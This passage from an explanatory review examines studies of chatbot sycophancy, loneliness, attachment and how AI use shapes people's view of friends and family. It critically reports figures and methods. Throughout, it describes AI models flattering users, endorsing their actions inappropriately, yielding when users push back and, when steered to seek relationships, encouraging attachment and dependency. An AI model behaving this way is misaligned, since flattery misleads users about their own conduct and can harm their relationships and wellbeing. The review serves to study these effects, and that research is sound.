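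The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a gap in percentage points, so it doesn't mean that the models endorsed 149 actions for every 100 that humans endorsed. On the advice requests, the 11 models averaged 87% and humans 39%, so the models' rate was more than twice as high. On the Reddit posts, no ratio can be calculated because the human rate was zero. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives 49% as the average for these two collections, which fits gaps of 48 and 51 points.

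The high rates on advice requests also depend on leaving out replies that took no explicit position, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies. Clear endorsements made up about 12% of all human replies, 19% of GPT-4o's and 39% of GPT-5's, while two small models were at about the human level or below it. Most of the models still endorsed users more often than humans did, but the woman would be more likely to get practical suggestions than a judgment of her behaviour.

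A chatbot can also flatter users through its suggestions. If a user asks how to make her sister apologise, giving her tips implies that her sister should. Cheng and colleagues tried to count this implicit approval separately, but their annotators couldn't reliably tell it from neutrality. Even explicit approval can be easy to miss. Stanford describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

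### Reddit as the judge

The 51% figure depends on treating the forum's verdict as the standard. Humans score 0% because the researchers picked posts where that verdict went against the poster. They took the verdict from the top comment, so even a post that had divided readers could count as a clear case. Other people reading the same posts would surely have sided with some of the posters.

The forum's readers are also strangers who will never meet the people involved, so they face no consequences for a harsh verdict. The advice requests don't avoid this problem, because all but 39 of the 3,027 human replies came from Reddit too, and the other 39 came from professional advice columnists. The woman's friend would probably be gentler with her than either group. For questions about companionship, a better baseline would be what people's own friends say when they hear the same story.

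Cheng and colleagues accept that Reddit reflects the norms of a particular, mostly American population. They report that their results held up when they used judgements from paid online workers instead. This deals with the worry that Reddit users are unusually harsh, although the paid workers were also strangers to the poster.

The 51% also does not on its own show a bias towards the user, because the models had to choose one of the forum's two verdicts, and random answers would have sided with about half the posters too. To distinguish bias from bad judgement, we would also need to know how often the models blamed people whom the forum had cleared. When the models could reply at length, they sided with the poster 56% of the time, which is only slightly further from chance. The advice requests are better evidence of a bias, because there the models took the user's side much more often than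 people did.

The harmful statements depend least on Reddit's verdicts. Two annotators checked a sample, and one judged that 85% of the statements described actions that would be harmful to affirm, while the other judged that 97% did. But the researchers had cut each statement out of a longer post. In one, someone had revealed a name because another person begged for it, and a friend would want to hear the rest of the story before responding.

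### More recent models

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, so the models they used are now old. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including several from 2026, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time when given messages written to elicit agreement and no personal information about the user. Some of the Claude models had rates close to zero. Because the rates vary so much, it makes little sense to talk about how sycophantic "AI" is in general.

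Models agreed most with the people who seemed least willing to be contradicted. Averaged across the 14 models, the rate was 34.2% when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% when it showed a lot. A chatbot is therefore more likely to agree with a woman who writes that she doesn't want to hear her sister's side than with one who is open to hearing it.

A rate near zero isn't necessarily ideal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' measure doesn't penalise a model for challenging someone who is right, so a model that argued with everybody would score very well.

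The best figures for real conversations come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships were the subject of only 12% of the 38,000 conversations, but by these figures they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

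In one common pattern, which would fit the woman's case closely, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, though it had only the user's account to go on. People also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15%. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Friends give in under pressure too, but a friend who has met the sister has her own reasons to keep disagreeing.

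These numbers aren't directly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' much higher 51%. Anthropic counted whole conversations, most of which probably gave Claude no reason to disagree, whereas every Reddit poster in Cheng and colleagues' sample had been judged wrong. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, using another version of Claude as the classifier, though it did publish an unflattering figure for relationships.

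Anthropic also used the patterns it had found to train newer models, and tested them on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It reports that on relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Because the test used only those conversations, it doesn't show that the rate in everyday use fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Companies have released newer models since, and their rates may differ.

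### When agreement is good support

People often tell someone about a quarrel because they want comfort. A chatbot can give the woman some comfort without judging what she did, by telling her that it makes sense to feel hurt. Telling her that she was right to hang up would endorse an action that also affected her sister.

Some actions deserve endorsement. Suppose someone has left a violent partner and wonders whether she was being selfish. Telling her she did the right thing is good support, but it would raise a model's action endorsement rate as much as praising someone for a cruel remark. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing people who ask for everyday advice isn't always harmful. For the advice requests, their measure of how often chatbots take the user's side can't show how often they should.

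Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, which works well for questions of fact. When a user describes a quarrel with their sister, though, whether agreement is inappropriate may depend on her side of the story, and neither the chatbot nor the researchers can ask her.

A good reply can also disagree with users who judge themselves too harshly. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

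A chatbot that has only one person's account of a dispute may seem to take that person's side even when it replies neutrally. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which is partly why their experiments on readiness to apologise had no neutral version. To avoid siding with the woman by accident, a chatbot may have to tell her plainly that her sister might describe the phone call differently.

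## Loneliness and attachment over weeks of use

A chatbot may be unfair to her sister, but several experiments suggest that the woman would feel less alone after talking to it at midnight. Whether she would be less lonely a month later, and how hard she would then find it to stop, are separate questions.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and three co-authors asked people to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

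| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a stranger online | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points after a conversation with the chatbot or the stranger. It fell less after watching YouTube, and that change wasn't statistically significant. People who did nothing became lonelier. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of a confusing question about the procedure, but the results were similar with those people included. Both kinds of conversation seemed to help, but the groups were too small to show that they work equally well.

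A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, suggests that a chatbot's manner affects loneliness. Every participant talked to GPT-4, but the instructions it was given varied. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1. A chatbot that would only help with sums, unit conversions and grammar had no significant effect. People rated the companion at 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant. Feeling heard, which is close to perceived responsiveness, statistically accounted for much of the companion's advantage. But the researchers didn't vary it separately from the other differences between the companion and the assistant.

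In a week-long experiment, 314 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes every day. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). Another 362 people had no chatbot and only answered the loneliness questions each day. Their loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day over the week, compared with 0.9 for the chatbot users. So each chat brought some relief, but there is no sign that the relief built up. The paper reports that the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group, but that comparison uses the chatbot users' loneliness straight after a chat.

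### Two weeks with a stranger or a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared a chatbot with a human partner over a longer period of two weeks. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a fellow first-year they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers told Sam to listen actively, validate feelings and express care, and students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost.

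404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9%. Chatting with Sam did no more to reduce loneliness than writing in the journal, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam. The loneliness result is compatible with De Freitas's results because his team measured loneliness within minutes of a chat, while Li's team measured it the day after the fortnight ended.

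Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it, and that this may be missing with chatbots. The experiment didn't test that directly. A student who texts a classmate for two weeks also gains an acquaintance she might meet at a lecture, which could make her less lonely even if neither offered much support. After the study, the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine.

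UBC quotes Dunn as cautioning that university students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might be more helpful to someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

### Turning warmth up and down

In a longer trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the chatbot acted as if it wanted a bond. They did this with a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour without written instructions.

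A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every fragment of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers changed these numbers.

1. They had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one that avoided a bond.
2. They trained a list of numbers, v, to be added to the activations at one middle layer. Adding v makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.
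3. In each conversation, they multiplied v by a chosen strength, λ:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

The model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as usual at λ = 0. If the woman mentioned her quarrel, the model might reply at λ = 1 that it had been through something similar and had been worrying about her, while at λ = −1 it might list three ways to resolve a disagreement.

Telling a model to be warm is simpler than steering it, but users can undo the instruction. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

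The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial only used values of λ between −1 and 1, but people with a warmer model probably still got more agreement, so agreement may explain some of the effects attributed to warmth.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of the AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss their own lives and half to debate government policy. In a second study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session with the AI and then answered more questions roughly a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

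### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but in addiction people can want something without liking it, as when a gambler no longer enjoys the game but still can't stay away. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt, each week, that their conversations had finished.

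In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so each accounted for about half of the change.

Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose in all groups by about 1.9 points a week, slightly faster with warmer versions, and was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the AI. Excitement fades in human relationships too, but Kirk and colleagues point out that in healthy ones attachment deepens as the relationship brings benefits.

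The rise in sadness came mostly from the final week, when people were about to lose the AI altogether. They were also about to finish a paid study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed, which may have made some of them sad. But the end of the study can't easily explain why people with warmer versions of the AI were sadder.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. Goodbye rates didn't differ significantly between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

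People who had talked to relationship-seeking AI for a month also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no significant effect on this rating a month later.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The woman might like a chatbot that asks how things went with her sister but not one that describes its own childhood.

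The researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where commercial products fall on this scale. Relationship-seeking rose by an average of 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, which is warmer than Llama's default and more than halfway to the most attractive setting. Companies usually train models on people's reactions to single exchanges, and the trial suggests that these reactions overstate how much users will like a warm manner after a month. The analysis stops in 2025, so it doesn't show whether newer models have gone past the most attractive setting.

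### Signs of dependency

Because averages can hide people whose liking and wanting change differently, Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how each person's ratings changed over the month. Both liking and wanting rose for 45.2% of them, and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call signals of dependency formation.

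That 23% is less alarming than it sounds because it is lower than chance would predict. Across all groups, about 68% of people wanted the AI more over time and 41% liked it less, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% would show both.

The randomised comparison is better evidence. The dependency pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who talked to relationship-seeking AI than among those who talked to relationship-avoiding AI, or about one extra person in every 23. When people also discussed emotional topics, the increase was about nine points, or one in every 11. The researchers tested only for an increase, which makes it easier for a result to count as statistically significant. The pattern also shows the direction of change but not its severity, so it could include someone who went from hardly caring about the AI to caring slightly.

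### Health after a month

Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health compared with relationship-avoiding AI. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) for emotional health, which covers depression, anxiety and well-being, and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) for social health, which covers loneliness and social connection. Both intervals exclude even what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding AI did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

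These figures compare one manner with another, so they can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. The single-session study gives a rough idea. People who had discussed their own lives for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the AI once, while those who had debated policy did slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something more useful. It is odd that debating policy would improve emotional health, and because this comparison isn't randomised, the two groups may have differed from the start.

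More structured conversations may help more than those in this trial, where the AI wasn't offering therapy. Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026), in *Human 2.0?*, review a randomised trial of 2,936 people in the United States in which chatbots led conversations on themes such as gratitude or meaning in life. Compared with a neutral conversation, these conversations improved well-being and reduced anxiety, at least in the short term.

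### Which comes first

Outside experiments, lonely people are more likely to use chatbots for company. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to find out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Dunn also led the texting experiment with Li, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

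*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four surveys conducted four months apart. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

The order in which loneliness and chatbot use increase can suggest which caused which. If someone feels isolated in January and confides in a chatbot more by May, loneliness may have led them to do so. If they confide more in May and feel lonelier by September, the chatbot may have contributed. Folk and Dunn found both patterns when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found only the first pattern.

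One possible reason is that a single question picks up passing feelings. People could feel cut off for a while after using a chatbot without any lasting change in their friendships. The second pattern could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Even if loneliness and chatbot use consistently changed in the same order, that wouldn't prove that one caused the other, since worsening depression could lead to both. Hedrih notes that the researchers asked about events such as a move or a break-up, which didn't predict more chatbot use, but slower changes are harder to rule out.

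### People who confide in Character.AI

Confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found signs of the opposite among people who use chatbots mainly for company. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats.

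Only 11.8% of the users gave companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". By either measure, users who sought companionship had lower well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively (β = −0.48 and −0.32). A third measure, based on the shared chats, gave a similar result. More intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being in the survey data, but not in the shared chats. The intensity scale includes questions about how emotionally connected people feel to their chatbots, so it partly measures enthusiasm.

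The size of the link depends on what else the model includes. In a model that controlled for the number of friends and relatives people could confide in, but not for how intensively they used chatbots, the link shrank from −0.48 to −0.22, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The number of close friends and relatives was much more strongly related to well-being (β = 0.49). Companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same extent whether people had many confidants or few, so the survey provides no evidence that chatbots made up for a lack of friends.

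Among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, those more willing to confide in it had lower well-being. The researchers didn't find this link when they identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot. Where the link does appear, it may be because people who were already struggling turned to the chatbot to talk about their problems. Of the chats with the most personal disclosures, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts.

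Zhang and colleagues surveyed participants only once, so they can't say whether companionship use lowered well-being or people with lower well-being turned to it. Participants needed more than a month's experience and at least three chatbots, so the survey left out anyone who had tried Character.AI briefly and given up.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", a quick fix that lacks what people need in the long run. The experiments by De Freitas and Li fit the idea of a quick fix, since people felt better after a chat but the benefit didn't seem to accumulate. The experiments don't show that the chats cause harm.

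### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Researchers often describe heavy users as attached, dependent or addicted. The psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, who led a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, argue that the evidence doesn't yet justify these words. They compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

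In attachment theory, which began with the study of children and their parents, a bond has four functions. People want to stay close to the other person, turn to them when upset, feel distressed when separated, and use them as a secure base for exploring the world. A friend would be a secure base for the woman if knowing she could go back to her friend afterwards gave her the courage to ring her sister. Impram and Szabo accept that people form meaningful bonds with AI, but conclude that the studies don't establish attachment in this sense.

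Kirk and colleagues measured some of these functions in their trial. They asked participants about sadness at parting and whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, but didn't test whether the AI gave anyone a secure base. "Attachment" therefore has a narrower meaning in that trial than in attachment theory.

A habit counts as an addiction only when people lose control over it, neglect other parts of their lives, or carry on despite real harm. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) counts at least four questionnaires for measuring ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and argues that research has not shown the impaired control and damage to daily life that addiction requires. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because she enjoys it may have a strong habit without having a disorder.

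The sceptics' argument is about what researchers have measured, so it doesn't show that nobody becomes attached or addicted. The review also covers literature only up to 2025 and is not presented as exhaustive, and its selection had to be reconstructed after the original search records were lost. Small studies, and even a trial of 2,000 people from the general population, would probably miss a serious problem that affected one user in several thousand.

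Researchers have little evidence about harm from chatbot companionship because people's chats are private. A group at Carnegie Mellon University is therefore reading court documents from cases of alleged harm (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). These documents can show how a relationship developed before something went wrong, but not how often that happens, since people who are content with their chatbot don't end up in court.

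### Assigned users and willing ones

People who choose a chatbot for company have lower well-being on average, but assigning people a chatbot for a few weeks seems to have little effect on their loneliness. In Li's experiment, using a chatbot affected loneliness no more than keeping a journal did, and in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, no more than playing word games did. Fang and colleagues found both patterns in one trial, where loneliness was associated with longer use but not with the type of chatbot assigned.

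The simplest explanation is that people who seek out a chatbot, or stay longer with one, were already lonelier or unhappier. But trials can also miss effects that matter to willing users. Most participants in a trial weren't looking for a companion, so they may have less to gain from one, and they talk for only a few minutes a day because researchers pay them to.

People who choose to use a chatbot often say it helps them. Dolan cites a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the app. Someone can be lonelier than most people and still less lonely than she would have been without Replika. Comparing her with other people can't show whether the app made her less lonely, and she can't know either, because she hasn't lived through the same months without it.

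Researchers could test the effects of a companion app by recruiting people who are about to sign up for one and asking a randomly chosen half to wait three months. Everyone in the trial would want a companion, so a difference between the groups would be much harder to attribute to the kind of person who chooses one. The experiment that paid ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks came close to this design, but hardly any of them were using it for company.

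## What people come to expect of friends and family

At midnight the woman may tell a chatbot about the quarrel, and over breakfast she may tell her friend the same story. The chatbot seemed to understand at once, but the friend gets up to answer the door, asks her to start again, and wonders aloud whether the sister had a point. The friend is listening as well as she ever did, but the woman can now compare her with a chatbot that is easier to talk to.

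According to the raised-standard hypothesis, people who get used to effortless understanding from a chatbot will judge friends and family by it and be less satisfied with them. This might not show up in how lonely they feel or how often they go out. It could also remove a safeguard, because friends can tell them that a chatbot's advice was bad only if they still think it worth the trouble to ask.

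*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in five experiments with 3,075 US adults. Every version of the AI used GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone and format. The researchers told the sycophantic AI to agree with users and support their views, while the neutral AI presented several perspectives without taking a side. GPT-4o tends to agree anyway, so they had a model remove any validating language from each neutral reply. This probably made the neutral AI more reserved than the chatbots most people use. Two of the experiments also included a challenging AI, which looked for flaws in the user's reasoning.

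### What people want from a friend

In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important it would be to get four kinds of support from a particular person close to them, and the others did the same for an AI chatbot. In the second, 391 people discussed such a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI and then rated the support it had given them. The table shows the differences as Cohen's d.

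| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Sycophantic AI rated above neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice and new perspectives) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

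People mainly want understanding and validation from those close to them, and a chatbot seems to provide more of both when it agrees. Agreeing did not detectably improve the quality of the information.

The two versions differed mainly in whether they affirmed the user, and people rated the affirming one much higher for understanding and care. This is odd, because a friend can understand the woman perfectly and still think she was wrong to hang up. A reader of the psychology newsletter that published Techno Sapiens' *New study* compared the reaction to that of toddlers who insist that anyone who understood their request would have to say yes.

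The second experiment compared one chatbot with another. Nobody rated a real conversation with a friend, so the experiment doesn't show that the sycophantic AI gave as much support as a friend would have.

### Expecting the next conversation to be harder

In the third experiment, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally go to with their problem. They discussed the problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go.

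After using the sycophantic AI, people expected that it would take more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, though slightly larger among people who had named a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

The result on effort is close to what the raised-standard hypothesis predicts, but every participant talked to a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic AI made friends seem harder work or the neutral AI made them seem easier. Someone who has just looked at a quarrel in several ways with the neutral AI might feel better prepared to explain it to a friend. The participants were also only making predictions, and the woman might find over breakfast that her friend understands sooner than she had feared.

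Feeling that one has talked enough isn't necessarily bad. If the woman has already been over the quarrel four times, her friend may be glad not to hear about it again. Missing that conversation matters more if the friend would have told her something the chatbot didn't. The feeling could also lead someone to skip a morning phone call after a midnight chat, although the study didn't measure whether anyone went on to have the conversation.

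### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth experiment is the most important because it followed people over time. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, randomly assigned participants to four groups, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. One group talked to a sycophantic AI, one to a neutral AI and one to a challenging AI, while the fourth had no AI conversations as part of the study.

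People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long. They chose from 16 topics, all about possibly unwise things the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because agreeing with the user could do some harm. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

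Each week, people rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller for people using the sycophantic AI than for those using the neutral one (d = 0.19). By the end of the study, those using the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family.

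The difference between the groups appeared early and persisted, rather than building gradually. The researchers can't tell how much anyone had changed since before the study, because the opening survey asked about AI chatbots in general and the weekly ones asked about the particular chatbot each person was using. People's sense that the AI understood them did grow over the three weeks, with both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, and it grew faster with the sycophantic one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood over time, perhaps because the model was weaker or because half of them were debating policy.

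People with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), but they didn't spend significantly less time with others (d = −0.03). One would expect this if their standards had risen. Complaining to an agreeable chatbot could also have turned them against the people they complained about, but in a separate experiment the researchers found no sign of this after one conversation.

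A more direct prediction of the hypothesis failed. If the chatbot had raised the standard, the sycophantic group should have felt less understood by those around them, but they didn't differ significantly from the neutral group (d = −0.08, p = 0.295). The researchers had named this as one of their main outcomes before the study began. Intellectual humility, meaning how ready people are to accept that they might be wrong, didn't differ significantly either. There was also no significant sign that the sycophantic AI had inflated people's views of themselves.

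Satisfaction, by contrast, was an exploratory measure. Researchers who register their plans in advance list the outcomes they will use to test their ideas, and may also list others to explore. The more outcomes they examine, the more likely it is that one will differ between groups by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues corrected the satisfaction result for comparing the sycophantic group with more than one other group, which left a p-value of 0.022, but that correction doesn't account for the number of outcomes. The finding is a good reason to run another study with satisfaction as the main outcome, but until someone does, it is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests.

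### Do people compare their friends with the chatbot?

To find out why satisfaction differed, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate factor. They compared how understood people felt by the AI and by other people. The AI scored 0.56 points lower than other people in the neutral group, but only 0.13 points lower in the sycophantic group.

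When the researchers accounted for the size of this gap, about 41% of the difference in satisfaction disappeared (0.08 of the 0.19 points). Feeling understood by the AI didn't explain the difference by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction fell because the AI came so close to matching the people in participants' lives. The woman, for example, would be disappointed with her friend because the chatbot was nearly as good, with none of the effort.

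The gap can seem to explain the lower satisfaction even if nobody ever compared a friend with a chatbot. It is the friends' score minus the AI's score, so someone whose friends rarely understand her will have a small gap. She would probably be dissatisfied with her social life even if she had never used a chatbot. Sycophantic AI also makes the gap smaller by raising the AI's score.

The researchers' explanation may still be right, but the analysis can't establish it, because they randomly assigned the chatbot and not the gap. They could test it more directly by asking a random half of participants to recall their last AI conversation just before rating an evening with friends. If people do make the comparison, those reminded of the chatbot should rate the evening lower.

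### Sycophantic AI or no AI

The groups that scored 5.51 and 5.70 had both been talking to a chatbot. The no-AI group took only the first and last surveys, and the paper gives no satisfaction result for it. The sycophantic AI may therefore have made people enjoy company less than they would have without a chatbot, or the neutral AI may have made them enjoy it more. For example, a chatbot that suggests reasons why someone's sister might have snapped at them could well make the next family dinner go better.

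This detail is easy to miss in Techno Sapiens, which describes the less satisfied people only as those "in the AI condition". That makes it sound as if they were compared with people who had no AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues report a small improvement in well-being among people who used AI compared with the no-AI group, but they call it only suggestive. The sycophantic version did no better or worse than the others. The improvement may have had little to do with the chatbots. The AI groups had spent three weeks regularly sitting down to think about their problems, while the no-AI group had nothing to do between surveys.

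Two other experiments provide limited evidence. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI, participants' satisfaction with social interactions rose slightly, but the increase was not quite statistically significant, and most of their AI use had been for work. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warmer and more sycophantic chatbot made no detectable difference to loneliness and social connection. But people can feel as connected to their friends as before and still find them harder work, so a study of loneliness and connection could miss what Ibrahim and colleagues found.

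### Which chatbot people choose

One might expect users to avoid sycophantic AI if it does make other people seem less satisfying. In the fifth experiment, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. The researchers labelled the versions only A, B and C, and varied which letter each one had. Participants then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

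54.6% of people preferred the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging AI more often said that it was the most objective.

People seem to have chosen agreement because they wanted a pleasant conversation, not because they mistook it for good advice. That was reasonable, and nobody had told them that agreement might affect how they felt about their friends. Even so, 45.4% chose one of the versions that didn't take their side.

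A three-turn conversation also gives little more than a first impression. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, much of a warm chatbot's extra appeal wore off within a month. The appeal of agreement may last longer, since people in the three-week experiment consistently rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful than the other versions.

Some people find that a chatbot's flattery makes them appreciate their friends more. In the newsletter Techno Sapiens, the writer describes asking ChatGPT about strength exercises and getting a reply so gushing that it was a reminder of how much better real friends and family are, since none of them would say "Elite move" without irony. The newsletter also suggests that people could learn from chatbots to make each other feel more understood. For example, the woman's friend could say that hanging up must have felt awful before asking about the sister's side. The friend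 would still be disagreeing, but the woman might mind it less.

### Small effects and millions of users

Most effects on how people see their friends and family are around 0.2 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in any one person. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they could still matter because so many people use chatbots for advice. In July 2026, The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* reported a YouGov poll in which 13% of US adults, which would be roughly 35 million people, said they had told a chatbot a secret or problem they had not told any human. Among adults under 30, 23% said they had confided in a chatbot before telling a person.

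A small shift in an average can have a larger effect at the extremes. If 10% of people are seriously dissatisfied with their social lives and satisfaction follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in everyone's satisfaction would raise that share to about 14%. In a population of 35 million, that would be about 1.4 million more people.

But those 35 million people haven't had the same experience as the experiment's participants. Many may have confided in a chatbot only once. The participants had four conversations a week about dubious decisions with a chatbot instructed to agree, and the researchers compared them with people using an unusually impartial one. Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that chatbots agree less consistently in ordinary use. The typical effect, if there is one, is therefore probably smaller than 0.2. Multiplying the estimate by 35 million also multiplies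 any error in it, and the error for satisfaction could be large.

The effect may fade over time if people get used to a flattering chatbot and stop taking it seriously, as they do with a colleague who praises everything. Or it may build up over years, particularly once the chatbot stores information about its users. If a user rings a friend less often because she expects the call to be hard work, the friend is affected too, and an experiment that measures only the user would miss this.

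The researchers looked for groups who were more affected, such as people with weaker social networks, and didn't find any. They take this as a sign that the effects reach ordinary users as well as vulnerable ones. But detecting a difference between two small effects requires far more people than detecting one small effect, so a study of this size could have missed a vulnerable group.

### Partners made to order

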